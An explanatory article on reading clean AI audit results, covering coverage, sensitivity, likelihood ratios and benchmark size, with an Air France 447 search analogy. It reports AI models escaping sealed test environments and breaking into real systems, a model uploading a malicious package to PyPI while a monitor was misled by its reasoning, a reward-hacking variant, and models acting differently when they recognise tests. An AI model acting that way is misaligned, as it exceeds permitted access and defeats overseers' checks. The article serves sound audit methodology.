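# Telling "no findings" apart from "no coverage" in AI audit reports

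## What a clean audit report can mean

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, for problems such as dangerous abilities, security holes or broken safety promises. Many audit reports list no problems. This may be because the system has none of the kind the auditors were looking for, but it may also be because they looked in the wrong place, their software stopped halfway, or their test could not have detected the problem. The report often looks the same in each case.

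The word "audit" has no settled definition in this field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party checks an organisation's claims or its compliance with standards. Others use the word more loosely to cover at least five activities.

Capability and safety evaluations give a model tasks and score the results. A capability evaluation might measure how far a model can help with a cyberattack, while a safety evaluation might measure how often the model refuses to help. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed, standardised set of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on such scores.

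In red teaming, people or automated systems attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing, so the outcome depends heavily on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use.

Security scans use software to inspect a model's files or the add-ons for an AI agent (a system that acts through tools rather than only answering). A saved model file or an agent skill (a package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do) can carry code that runs when someone loads it.

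Transcript monitoring means reviewing records of what a model did, either live or afterwards. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases the review found in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations.

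Third-party assessments of a company can cover its information security, internal use of AI and safety decision-making as well as individual models, though some are much narrower. OpenAI sorts its work with outsiders into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods and probing by subject experts. In November 2026 it announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", a programme that many safety researchers think falls far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

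### The basic terms

An *instrument* is whatever examines the system, such as a scanner, a benchmark, a monitor, a red team or a human auditor. A *finding* is a problem that the instrument detected and the report includes, so a problem that a scanner detected but an analyst struck out is not a finding. A *clean result* is a report, or part of one, that includes no findings. It shows only what the report contains, so drawing a conclusion about the system requires further evidence.

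Part of that evidence is *coverage*, the share of a stated set of items, checks or conditions for which the instrument produced a *definitive judgment*, either "problem found" or "no problem found". Errors, timeouts and "not applicable" results do not count. "90 percent coverage" is meaningless unless the reader knows what set it refers to. An *untested region* is any part of the system, its uses or its risks for which the instrument produced no definitive judgment.

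*Sensitivity* is the probability that the instrument reports a problem when it examines something that has one. It can be low even when coverage is complete, because a scanner can open every file and still recognise no attacks. Coverage and sensitivity multiply, so a scanner that classifies half of all files and catches 90 percent of the bad ones among them catches 45 percent of the bad files overall. This assumes that bad files are no harder to process than good ones, which is often false.

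### Six causes of a blank

At best, a clean audit report means that the problem is absent. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and ran its own models through it. Eight production models attacked in 0 percent of runs. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks for reward, attacked in 38 percent. Because the variant attacked, readers can tell the zeros apart from those of a broken simulation in which no model ever attacks. The zeros still apply only to a simplified simulation, not to everything the models might do elsewhere.

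A blank can also mean that the area was out of scope. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that a benchmark measures how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that developers fixed in advance, and that no attacker working inside that set can see a harm outside it. In a current open-weight model, Gaikwad found harms that surfaced with non-English prompts and that English benchmarks miss.

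People do not always choose such gaps or know about them. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the transcripts that belonged in its July review, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Until then, anyone who assumed the 141,006 runs were the whole population would have counted the missing set as clean. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for almost a year, a setting meant for internal use disabled both blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. A reviewer would have found that log empty whatever the contractors had typed.

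Sometimes a planned check did not finish. *Beyond F1* (2026), which compares scanners for model files, includes 48 families of malicious files that the scanner ModelScan never finished analyzing. Another scanner, Fickling, detected all 48. A user who had only ModelScan and read "no threat reported" as "no threat" would have accepted them all.

A clean report can also come from a check that ran to completion but could not have detected the problem. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) propose testing a platform's claimed accuracy in content moderation against its own appeal records. Every removal that the platform reverses on appeal, on the original evidence, counts as an admitted error. If admitted errors alone exceed the error rate that the platform declared tolerable, it has missed its target. Suppose the tolerable rate is 3 percent, but users can appeal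 only 2 percent of removals. Reversals can then never exceed 2 percent, so the check will find no breach even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want analysts to set a criterion in advance for identifying cases that the check could never have diagnosed, and to report those cases as uninformative rather than clean.

In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. In its written reasoning, the model had described its surroundings as a simulation, so the monitor classed the activity as permitted. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The monitor had full coverage of the transcript but very little sensitivity to this kind of case.

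Whether a problem was "out of scope" or the audit "could not detect" it depends on what the report claims. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested with a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds. That scenario was out of scope if the report claims only that certain scenarios were run, but its absence is a weakness in the test if the report claims to have tested for recklessness.

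An instrument may also detect a problem that someone then grades too low or dismisses. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, some of which rewarded cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A grading rule can have the same effect without a reviewer. If a summary counts only problems graded "high", it will show zero when the only problem found is a data leak graded "medium".

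The remaining cause is that the system behaved differently under test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 often said it was being tested during evaluations by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Apollo was right not to draw a conclusion about alignment, since good behaviour from a model that knows it is being tested is weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's re-creation of the PyPI incident, its newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake.

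### A scan of 200 checks

In an invented example, a contractor scans an online shop's new customer-service agent before it goes live. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds. The contractor has planned 200 checks, with the following outcomes.

| Outcome | Checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without a finding | 110 | Attempts to override the agent's instructions; searches for exposed passwords |
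| Stopped before a judgment | 40 | Refund checks; the test copy of the payment service timed out |
| Not applicable | 20 | Voice checks; the agent handles only text |
| Never run | 30 | Attempts to see another customer's orders; these need two test accounts, and nobody had created the second |

The summary has one line: "0 findings".

That line is true, but a reader can infer little from it alone except that the report lists no problems from the scan. The scan could have completed 200 checks, 110, or none, because a scan that crashed on launch would produce the same line.

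The breakdown shows that the scanner reached a definitive judgment on 110 of 200 planned checks (55 percent), or about 61 percent of the 180 that applied. A reader can fairly say that those 110 checks, which covered instruction overrides and exposed passwords, turned up nothing. How reassuring that is depends on the scanner's sensitivity, which neither the summary nor the table includes.

A reader cannot infer from the 110 clean checks that the other 70 would also have come back clean. Those 70 are all of the refund checks and all of the checks on keeping customers apart, which are probably the two things the shop would most regret getting wrong. Even if the agent would refund any order to any card, this scan would have produced the same result. The agent may also have no problems in these areas, since a missing judgment is not evidence of a fault. Finding out takes only routine work: repairing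 the test payment service, creating the second account and running the checks again.

The 20 inapplicable checks are also worth a brief look. The scanner classified them using its information about the agent, so if the shop adds a telephone line next month, they will apply but will not have been run.

Some gaps don't appear even in the full table. If a third of the shop's customers write in Spanish and all 200 checks are in English, no row will show that Spanish was untested. The 110 clean checks could include some where an analyst dismissed a warning too readily, or where the agent behaved well only because the customer had a name like "Test User 1".

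### Who reads the summary

Most people who act on a line like "0 findings" did not run the scan. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to let businesses and government agencies rely on shared assessments instead of examining advanced AI systems themselves, and they count investors and insurers among the readers. A buyer who relies on the summary therefore usually has no way to reconstruct the missing coverage table. Companies that deploy someone else's model are in the same position, and they pass the consequences on to the public. Most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy it without building it, as Miriam Vogel, head of EqualAI, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

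Readers also tend to assume that an audit guarantees more than the auditor set out to check. Brundage and colleagues call this the "expectations gap" in their glossary, and give the example of a public that believes an audit rules out fraud. They propose that auditors state the scope, the level of assurance and the conditions under which a conclusion holds. Under their proposal, the board would get the full report, but outsiders could receive a summarised or redacted version. That version would still need to show whether the auditors completed 110 checks or 200.

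Governments are starting to read audit reports too. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and where the work goes wrong. Members of the US Congress have already asked Anthropic whether and when they would get METR's findings in full. In the same letter, published on the website of the Office of Rep. Casar, they noted that one break-in had gone undetected for roughly three months.

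## When failing to find a problem is evidence that there is none

People often warn against trusting a clean result by saying that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Altman and Bland (1995) apply this warning to medical trials in a paper with that title. Researchers often call a trial "negative" if the difference it found between two treatments was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than 5 percent of the time. Altman and Bland object that the word suggests the trial showed there was no difference, when usually it only failed to show one.

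One of their examples is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation in the trial's report suggested that it needed 1,800 patients, but the researchers enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had only a 5 percent chance of reaching statistical significance even if one treatment was better by the margin the researchers cared about. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval (roughly, the range of differences that fit the data) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

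Mistakes like this can have serious consequences. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after heart attacks, only five found a statistically significant effect. Researchers who pooled the trials found that the drugs cut deaths by 22 percent. Altman and Bland blame the many non-significant results for a long delay before doctors recognized streptokinase's benefits.

All of this concerns weak tests and may not apply to a strong test that finds nothing. Even Dugald Bell, the geologist credited with the slogan, did not always apply it. In 1895 a critic of the theory that an ice sheet had carried stray boulders across England asked where the ice sheet's debris was, and a colleague of Bell's quoted the slogan to defend the theory. Two years later, Bell argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it would have left traces all over the country and people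 had found hardly any.

### Why the slogan is not literally true

Probability theory can explain why Bell's argument was reasonable. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, sets out the reasoning in a comment on a paper by his fellow philosopher Elliott Sober. Their example is an expedition that looks for fossils of a form intermediate between two species, but the argument works for any instrument and any problem. It has three premises:

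1. A result favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Philosophers call this the law of likelihood.
2. The instrument is more likely to report the problem if the problem exists than if it does not.
3. A completed check either reports the problem or comes back clean, so the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one.

Suppose a scanner reports a problem 70 percent of the time when there is one and 10 percent of the time when there is none. It then comes back clean 30 percent of the time when there is a problem and 90 percent of the time when there is none, so a clean result favours "no problem" by three to one. Any test that provides evidence for a problem when it finds one must also provide some evidence against a problem when it finds none. Sober therefore thinks that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence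 of absence" is false if taken literally, and that its users must mean that absence of evidence is usually only very weak evidence of absence.

The argument applies to a blank in an audit report only if its premises hold, and the third premise requires a completed check. Strevens excludes an expedition that hasn't returned yet and one whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields, since neither is evidence of absence. Like the expedition with the broken truck, the 40 refund checks that timed out in the online shop's scan were never completed, so they aren't evidence that there is no problem.

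The second premise fails when the instrument cannot detect the problem. The physicist Arthur Eddington had a parable about this, which the University of St Andrews reproduces in a collection of his remarks. A fish scientist casts a net and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller creatures that the net isn't adapted to catch. The scientist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish".

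A net with a two-inch mesh would bring up no small fish even if the sea were full of them, so their absence from the catch is no evidence that there are none, even after a thousand more casts. But if everything in the catch has gills, that is some evidence that all sea creatures do, because the mesh has no obvious tendency to let creatures without gills escape. An instrument can be good at finding one kind of problem and useless for another, so its sensitivity has to be judged separately for each kind. The scientist could reply that anything the net can't catch isn't a fish. An evaluator could similarly define "harmful output" as whatever an English-language benchmark detects, and so never count harms that appear in other languages.

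The second premise can also fail in the opposite direction. An AI model might hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation. Navaie (2026) warns in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an apparent pass may then be evidence of deception. Suppose a deceptive model passes a test 99 percent of the time because it is careful, while a harmless model passes 95 percent of the time because it sometimes makes mistakes. A pass then makes deception slightly more likely than it was before the test.

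### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Three quantities determine the strength of a clean result. The first, *c*, is the probability that the problem, if it exists, lies in the region that the instrument examined and reached a judgment about. The second, *s*, is the instrument's sensitivity. The third, *f*, is its false alarm rate, the probability that it reports a problem when there is none.

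To catch a problem, the instrument has to look in the right place and also recognise what is there. It does both with probability *cs*, so if the problem exists, the result is clean with probability 1 − *cs*. If there is no problem, the result is clean unless there is a false alarm, which gives 1 − *f*. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio* of a clean result:

(1 − *cs*) / (1 − *f*)

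A ratio below 1 makes the problem less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. To apply the ratio, a reader converts their prior, the probability they gave the problem before the test, to odds and multiplies those odds by the ratio. A prior of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If *cs* is 0.9 and there are no false alarms, the ratio is 0.1 and the new odds are 0.025, which is a probability of about 2.4 percent. The table gives the probability of the problem after a clean result for three priors, all with *f* = 0.

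| *cs* | Likelihood ratio | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 2.8% | 12% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The second row fits the earlier example of a scanner that catches 45 percent of bad files. A clean report from that scanner only lowers the chance that a file is bad from 20 percent to 12 percent, though many people would find it reassuring.

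Setting *f* to zero is reasonable if analysts confirm every alarm before it goes into the report, but *s* must then account for the chance that they dismiss a real problem. If analysts don't confirm every alarm, false alarms make a clean result weaker evidence that there is no problem. For example, if an instrument examines everything, catches 90 percent of real problems and raises a false alarm on half of all sound systems, a clean result lowers a 20 percent prior to 4.8 percent. With no false alarms, it would lower the prior to 2.4 percent.

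The formula omits the case where a problem exists in the unexamined region and the instrument raises a false alarm about something else. Including it changes the numerator to 1 − *cs* − (1 − *c*)*f*. The correction matters most when *c* is small. At *c* = 0, the original formula would make a clean result evidence *for* the problem, while the corrected one gives exactly 1, as it should when the instrument examined nothing relevant. The two formulas agree whenever *f* is zero.

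Altman and Bland's trial of 100 patients is an extreme case. It had about a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the stated margin, and about the same chance if they did not differ at all, because of the conventional significance threshold. A non-significant result was therefore about 95 percent likely either way, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the result was worthless as evidence about a difference of that size. The confidence interval was more useful because it counted against differences of more than 20 points, and a larger trial would have narrowed it.

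### Why *c* is not the share of checks completed

The value of *c* depends on where a problem is likely to be, so the percentage of completed checks can be a misleading estimate of it. In the online shop's scan, the contractor completed 110 of the 180 checks that applied, or 61 percent. With a sensitivity of 0.9, using 0.61 for *c* would lower a prior of 20 percent to about 10 percent. But none of the completed checks covered refunds or keeping customers' data apart. If the shop's owner believes that four out of five serious problems in such agents occur in those two areas, *c* is only 0.2, and the clean result lowers the prior only to 17 percent.

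The share can also be lower than *c*. If the contractor had run only the 70 checks on refunds and customer data, the share would have been 39 percent and *c* would have been 0.8.

Problems may be more common where nobody has looked, because developers tend to fix what their tests catch and attackers can choose a kind of file that they know a scanner fails on. For example, ModelScan never finished analysing 48 families of malicious files. These would have counted as a small gap in coverage, even though every file in the gap was malicious.

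A clean result is also no evidence that the part of the system the instrument skipped is free of faults. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an agent has one serious fault, which is equally likely to be in either half of its code. A scanner with a sensitivity of 0.9 examines one half and finds nothing. The probability of a fault in the examined half drops from 10 percent to 1.1 percent. In the other half it rises from 10 percent to 11 percent, because if there is a fault, it is now more likely to be there. If each half could have a fault independently of the other, the probability for the unexamined half would stay at 10 percent.

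### The search for Air France 447

People who plan searches for wrecks at sea use the same mathematics. They divide the ocean into cells and estimate, for each one, how likely it is to contain the wreck and how likely the search is to detect the wreck if it is there. Multiplying the two numbers for each cell and adding up the results gives the probability that the search will succeed. This probability is *cs* for a search whose sensitivity varies from place to place.

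Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Investigators worked out that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of the aircraft's last known position. The plane's two flight recorders each had a beacon that should have sent out an acoustic signal underwater for about 40 days. From 10 June to 10 July, two ships listened for the beacons, mainly along the intended flight path, and heard nothing. A sonar search in August covered an area the ships had not swept, and another followed in April and May 2010, but neither found the wreck.

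In July 2010 the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, asked a group of search analysts to turn all this into a map of where the wreck might be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they did it in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*. They represented the possible locations as 75,000 points. For each failed search, they multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. Since the wreck certainly existed, a failed search could only shift probability from one place to another. In an audit, a failed search also shifts some probability to the possibility that there is no problem.

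Stone and colleagues estimated that the sensors in the acoustic sweep had at least a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres. They capped the figure at 0.9 because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. Data from earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it was 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The analysts averaged the two figures, counting the second for three quarters of the total, and got 0.77. Points within range of the ships therefore kept 23 percent of their earlier weight.

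The analysts trusted the search of the ocean surface much less. Aircraft and ships had gone almost six days without finding any debris, which seemed very unlikely under the analysts' assumptions. They therefore allowed a 0.7 probability that this search had been ineffective for reasons they did not know.

Because they doubted the beacons, they also drew a second map, which assumed that neither beacon had worked. Under that assumption, the acoustic sweep had zero sensitivity, so hearing nothing was no reason to avoid the area the ships had covered. The 2011 search found the wreck on 3 April, after one week of searching under water. It lay in a high-probability part of the second map, inside the area the ships had swept almost two years earlier.

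In 2011 the BEA told FlightGlobal that either the impact had silenced the beacons or the crews "had not searched properly with the equipment". Stone and colleagues favour the first explanation, because a recovered beacon gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), however, calls the examination of that beacon inconclusive because it took place more than two years after the crash, and also lists weaknesses in the acoustic search. A submarine and a research ship searched with acoustic equipment that nobody had tested on beacon signals. The crews also did not record the raw sound from the US Navy's towed sensors, so nobody could check it later for a faint signal.

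The sweep had covered about 22,000 square kilometres, or 76 percent of the original target. The BEA graded each square by the reliability of the equipment used there, but it calculated the grades on the assumption that the beacons would work. A mistake in that assumption would affect every square, so even a careful map of strong and weak coverage could not reveal it.

Stone, the lead analyst, explains in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) that a single calculation covering both the beacons and the location would have been better than two separate maps. To see why in a simplified example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the wreck is in the swept area, an 80 percent chance that the beacons work (either both or neither), and a 90 percent chance of hearing working beacons within range. If no beacon is heard, the chance that the wreck is in the swept area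 falls to 22 percent, but the chance that the beacons are dead rises from 20 to 31 percent. If the wreck is in fact in the swept area, the chance that the beacons are dead is 71 percent. Each later search that fails elsewhere raises both the chance that the wreck is in the swept area and the chance that the beacons are dead.

Repeating the sweep would have helped little. The ships could not have detected a dead beacon no matter how often they went back, so the chance of detection in this example could never exceed 80 percent.

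### Unknown sensitivity and arbitrary priors

Strevens raises a harder objection to relying on clean results. Everyone can agree that when an expedition finds no fossil of an intermediate form, this is slight evidence that the form never existed. The strength of that evidence depends on where the animals lived, how often their remains fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists will disagree about all of these. Strevens argues that agreeing on the direction of the evidence is worthless without some agreement on its strength, because nobody can tell whether the form never existed or the expedition hardly looked.

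One genuine fossil proves that a life form existed, however unlikely the dig was to find it. In the same way, one confirmed break-in proves that an AI agent can break into a system, however poor the test was, but people can keep disputing a clean result from the same test.

Strevens suggests that when statisticians say "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", they mean that it is not *objective* evidence. He suspects that this claim goes too far, because no amount of fruitless searching would then count unless the search was exhaustive.

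Unlike fossil hunters, AI auditors can plant what they are looking for. They can measure a scanner's sensitivity, *s*, by running it on files known to be malicious, at least for files of that kind. Even without a measurement, *s* cannot be greater than 1, so with no false alarms the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 1 − *c*. The shop's owner, who puts *c* at 0.2, can therefore calculate without knowing *s* that a clean result lowers a 20 percent prior to 16.7 percent at best.

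The value of *c* is harder to determine. Navaie points out that the possible inputs and outputs of a capable AI system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance. An auditor can still list what the tests covered, so that readers can judge how much of what worries them the tests left out.

People also object that the priors are arbitrary, and the 20 percent used here is invented. But the likelihood ratio is the same in every column of the table, so an auditor can report what was examined and how sensitive the test was, and leave the prior to the reader. A regulator who starts at 50 percent and a buyer who starts at 5 percent will reach different conclusions from the same clean result, but they can agree on how much that result should change their odds if they agree on *c*. They may disagree on *c*, because it is itself a prior about where problems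 tend to be.

The statistician Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, adds that this kind of analysis accounts only for the uncertainties that the analysts choose to include. For instance, Stone and colleagues combined three crash scenarios with weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, and Welsh asks whether the final map reflected any doubt about those weights.

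Weak evidence of absence can still help decide what to investigate next. The philosopher Matthew Brewer defends scientists who treat missing evidence as evidence of absence, arguing that this gives them a framework for examining their other assumptions. An auditor taking this approach would treat a clean result as provisionally correct and ask what else must be true for it to be correct, such as that the test accounts worked and the model did not recognise the test. Such a result justifies running more checks, but not releasing a product.

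The auditor should not set *cs* to 1. Doing so assumes that the search could not have missed anything, so finding nothing would reduce the probability of a problem to zero, and no later evidence could raise it. Welsh notes that the Air France team would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area that had already been searched.

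## How much a clean test of a given size can show

A clean result on many similar prompts sets an approximate limit on how often the model can be failing, and the limit depends on the number of prompts. For example, an evaluator might send a model 520 requests for harmful content, the number of prompts in the widely used public benchmark AdvBench, and find that the model handles all of them safely.

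### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of such prompts to which the model gives a harmful response. The model then handles one prompt safely with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible, set this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

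*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues ask surgeons to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has performed an operation 50 times without a death can only rule out death rates above about 6 percent.

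For 520 clean prompts, the exact equation gives a limit of 0.57 percent, or one harmful response in 174. A model at that limit would give about 5,700 harmful responses to a million such prompts.

The 0.57 percent limit comes with "95 percent confidence" because a model with a higher rate would give at least one harmful response in at least 95 percent of 520-prompt runs. The chance that the model's rate is below the limit also depends on what the reader believed before the test, so it need not be 95 percent. Readers with no particular belief can use a "noninformative" prior, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different noninformative priors can give conflicting results. After 520 clean prompts, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.19 percent, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives half that.

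The same paper warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. A buyer who assumed the new model fails 0.57 percent of the time would prefer an older model with a known rate of 0.4 percent, even though the new one is probably safer.

The limit also applies only to harm that the grader recognises. If an automated grader recognises 80 percent of harmful responses, the limit for 520 prompts rises from 0.57 to 0.72 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, similarly recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects as well as how many patients it followed.

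### How often an unsafe model passes

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known fault passes the test. A model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4 percent chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing all 520. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this "false certification" and calculates that reducing its probability below 5 percent takes about 2,995 prompts. The table gives the chance of a clean run for several true rates of harmful response.

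| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts to catch. The 520 prompts will almost certainly expose a model that fails 1 percent of the time, but they will very likely miss the fault in one that fails once in 10,000.

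Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and favours skilled red teaming over ever larger benchmarks. That position suits companies that sell security testing, but anyone can check the paper's arithmetic. The harm rates are less certain, because developers have published few estimates for current models and Kaur had to assume values.

### What a benchmark can and cannot prove

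Kaur also calculates how far a clean run should change someone's mind. Few models have a harm rate of exactly zero, so the calculation compares two rates: an elevated rate *p* and an acceptable rate *rp*. Kaur usually sets *r* to 0.5, because safety reports most often claim to have halved the rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is then

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

Suppose the elevated rate of harmful responses is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000. A model with the elevated rate has a 59.4 percent chance of giving no harmful responses to 520 prompts, which is 0.77 times the 77.1 percent chance for a model with the acceptable rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated one only from 50 to 44 percent after a clean run. The evidence is weak because the expected numbers of harmful responses are only 0.52 and 0.26, so zero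 is likely at either rate. At rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the expected numbers are 5.2 and 2.6, and a clean run lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 7 percent.

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which a single result could shift the odds, given the most testing an evaluator can do. A clean run is the strongest evidence of safety that a benchmark with fixed prompts can give, so the ceiling depends on the number of prompts. Rescoring or summarising the responses cannot raise the ceiling, because it adds no information about the model.

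The ceiling leads to a *boundary rate*. Suppose an evaluator can afford *N* independent prompts and needs a clean run to multiply the odds of the elevated rate by *t* or less. Setting the likelihood ratio equal to *t* and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = −ln *t* / (*N*(1 − *r*))

Kaur's main example uses *N* = 100,000 and *t* = 0.5, which puts the boundary for the elevated rate at about 1 in 72,000. If the rate is lower than that, no clean run of up to 100,000 prompts can halve the odds. If it is higher, a run within that limit can, and the evaluator can calculate how many prompts it needs before starting.

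The choice of *t* depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs *t* = 0.01. The boundary then rises to about 1 in 11,000.

Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates. The boundary also depends on the grader. A stricter grader that counts borderline responses as harmful will find a higher rate in a category, which can make it high enough for a benchmark to detect.

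### When one failure outweighs a clean run

A run with exactly one harmful response has a likelihood ratio of

(1/*r*) × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ⁻¹

For 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 1.54. One harmful response therefore multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54, while a clean run divides them by only 1.3. At higher rates the clean run carries more weight. The two weigh the same at the *crossing rate*, which is approximately

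*p* = ln(1/*r*) / (2*n*(1 − *r*))

If a model responds harmfully to 1 in 750 prompts, a test of 520 prompts has about an even chance of finding no harmful responses. If the model's rate is either a normal 1 in 1,000 or an elevated 1 in 500, a clean run divides the odds that it is elevated by 1.7, and exactly one harmful response multiplies them by only 1.2.

In Kaur's comparison, a clean run of 520 prompts and a run with one harmful response both favour the safer hypothesis over an elevated failure rate of 1 percent. A model that fails 1 percent of the time should give about five harmful responses in 520 prompts, so even one is surprisingly few. The clean run divides the odds of the elevated rate by about 14 and the run with one failure divides them by about 7, so the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. But a clean run cannot cancel out a failure that an evaluator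 has reproduced, because that failure already proves the model is capable of it.

### A ladder of claims

Kaur uses these formulas to list claims that a clean run can support and the number of prompts each claim needs, assuming independent prompts and *r* = 0.5.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below a stated limit (95% confidence) | any number | any number | any number | any number |
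| The odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The columns are best read as rates an evaluator wants to rule out, since an evaluator who already knew the rate would not need the test. With 520 clean prompts, a developer can claim a tenfold shift away from a rate of 1 in 100. If the developer is worried about a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same run shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 174. Keeping false passes below 5 percent takes fewer prompts than a tenfold shift because it ignores the chance that the safer model would also fail.

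Kaur compares these numbers with the sizes of eight public test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to have at least a 95 percent chance of catching a problem that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough to have that chance at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Comparing two models is harder. If one fails on 1 percent of prompts and the other on 0.5 percent, a comparison using AdvBench has a 22.6 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and even the largest suite gives only a 59.3 percent chance. An 80 percent chance would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

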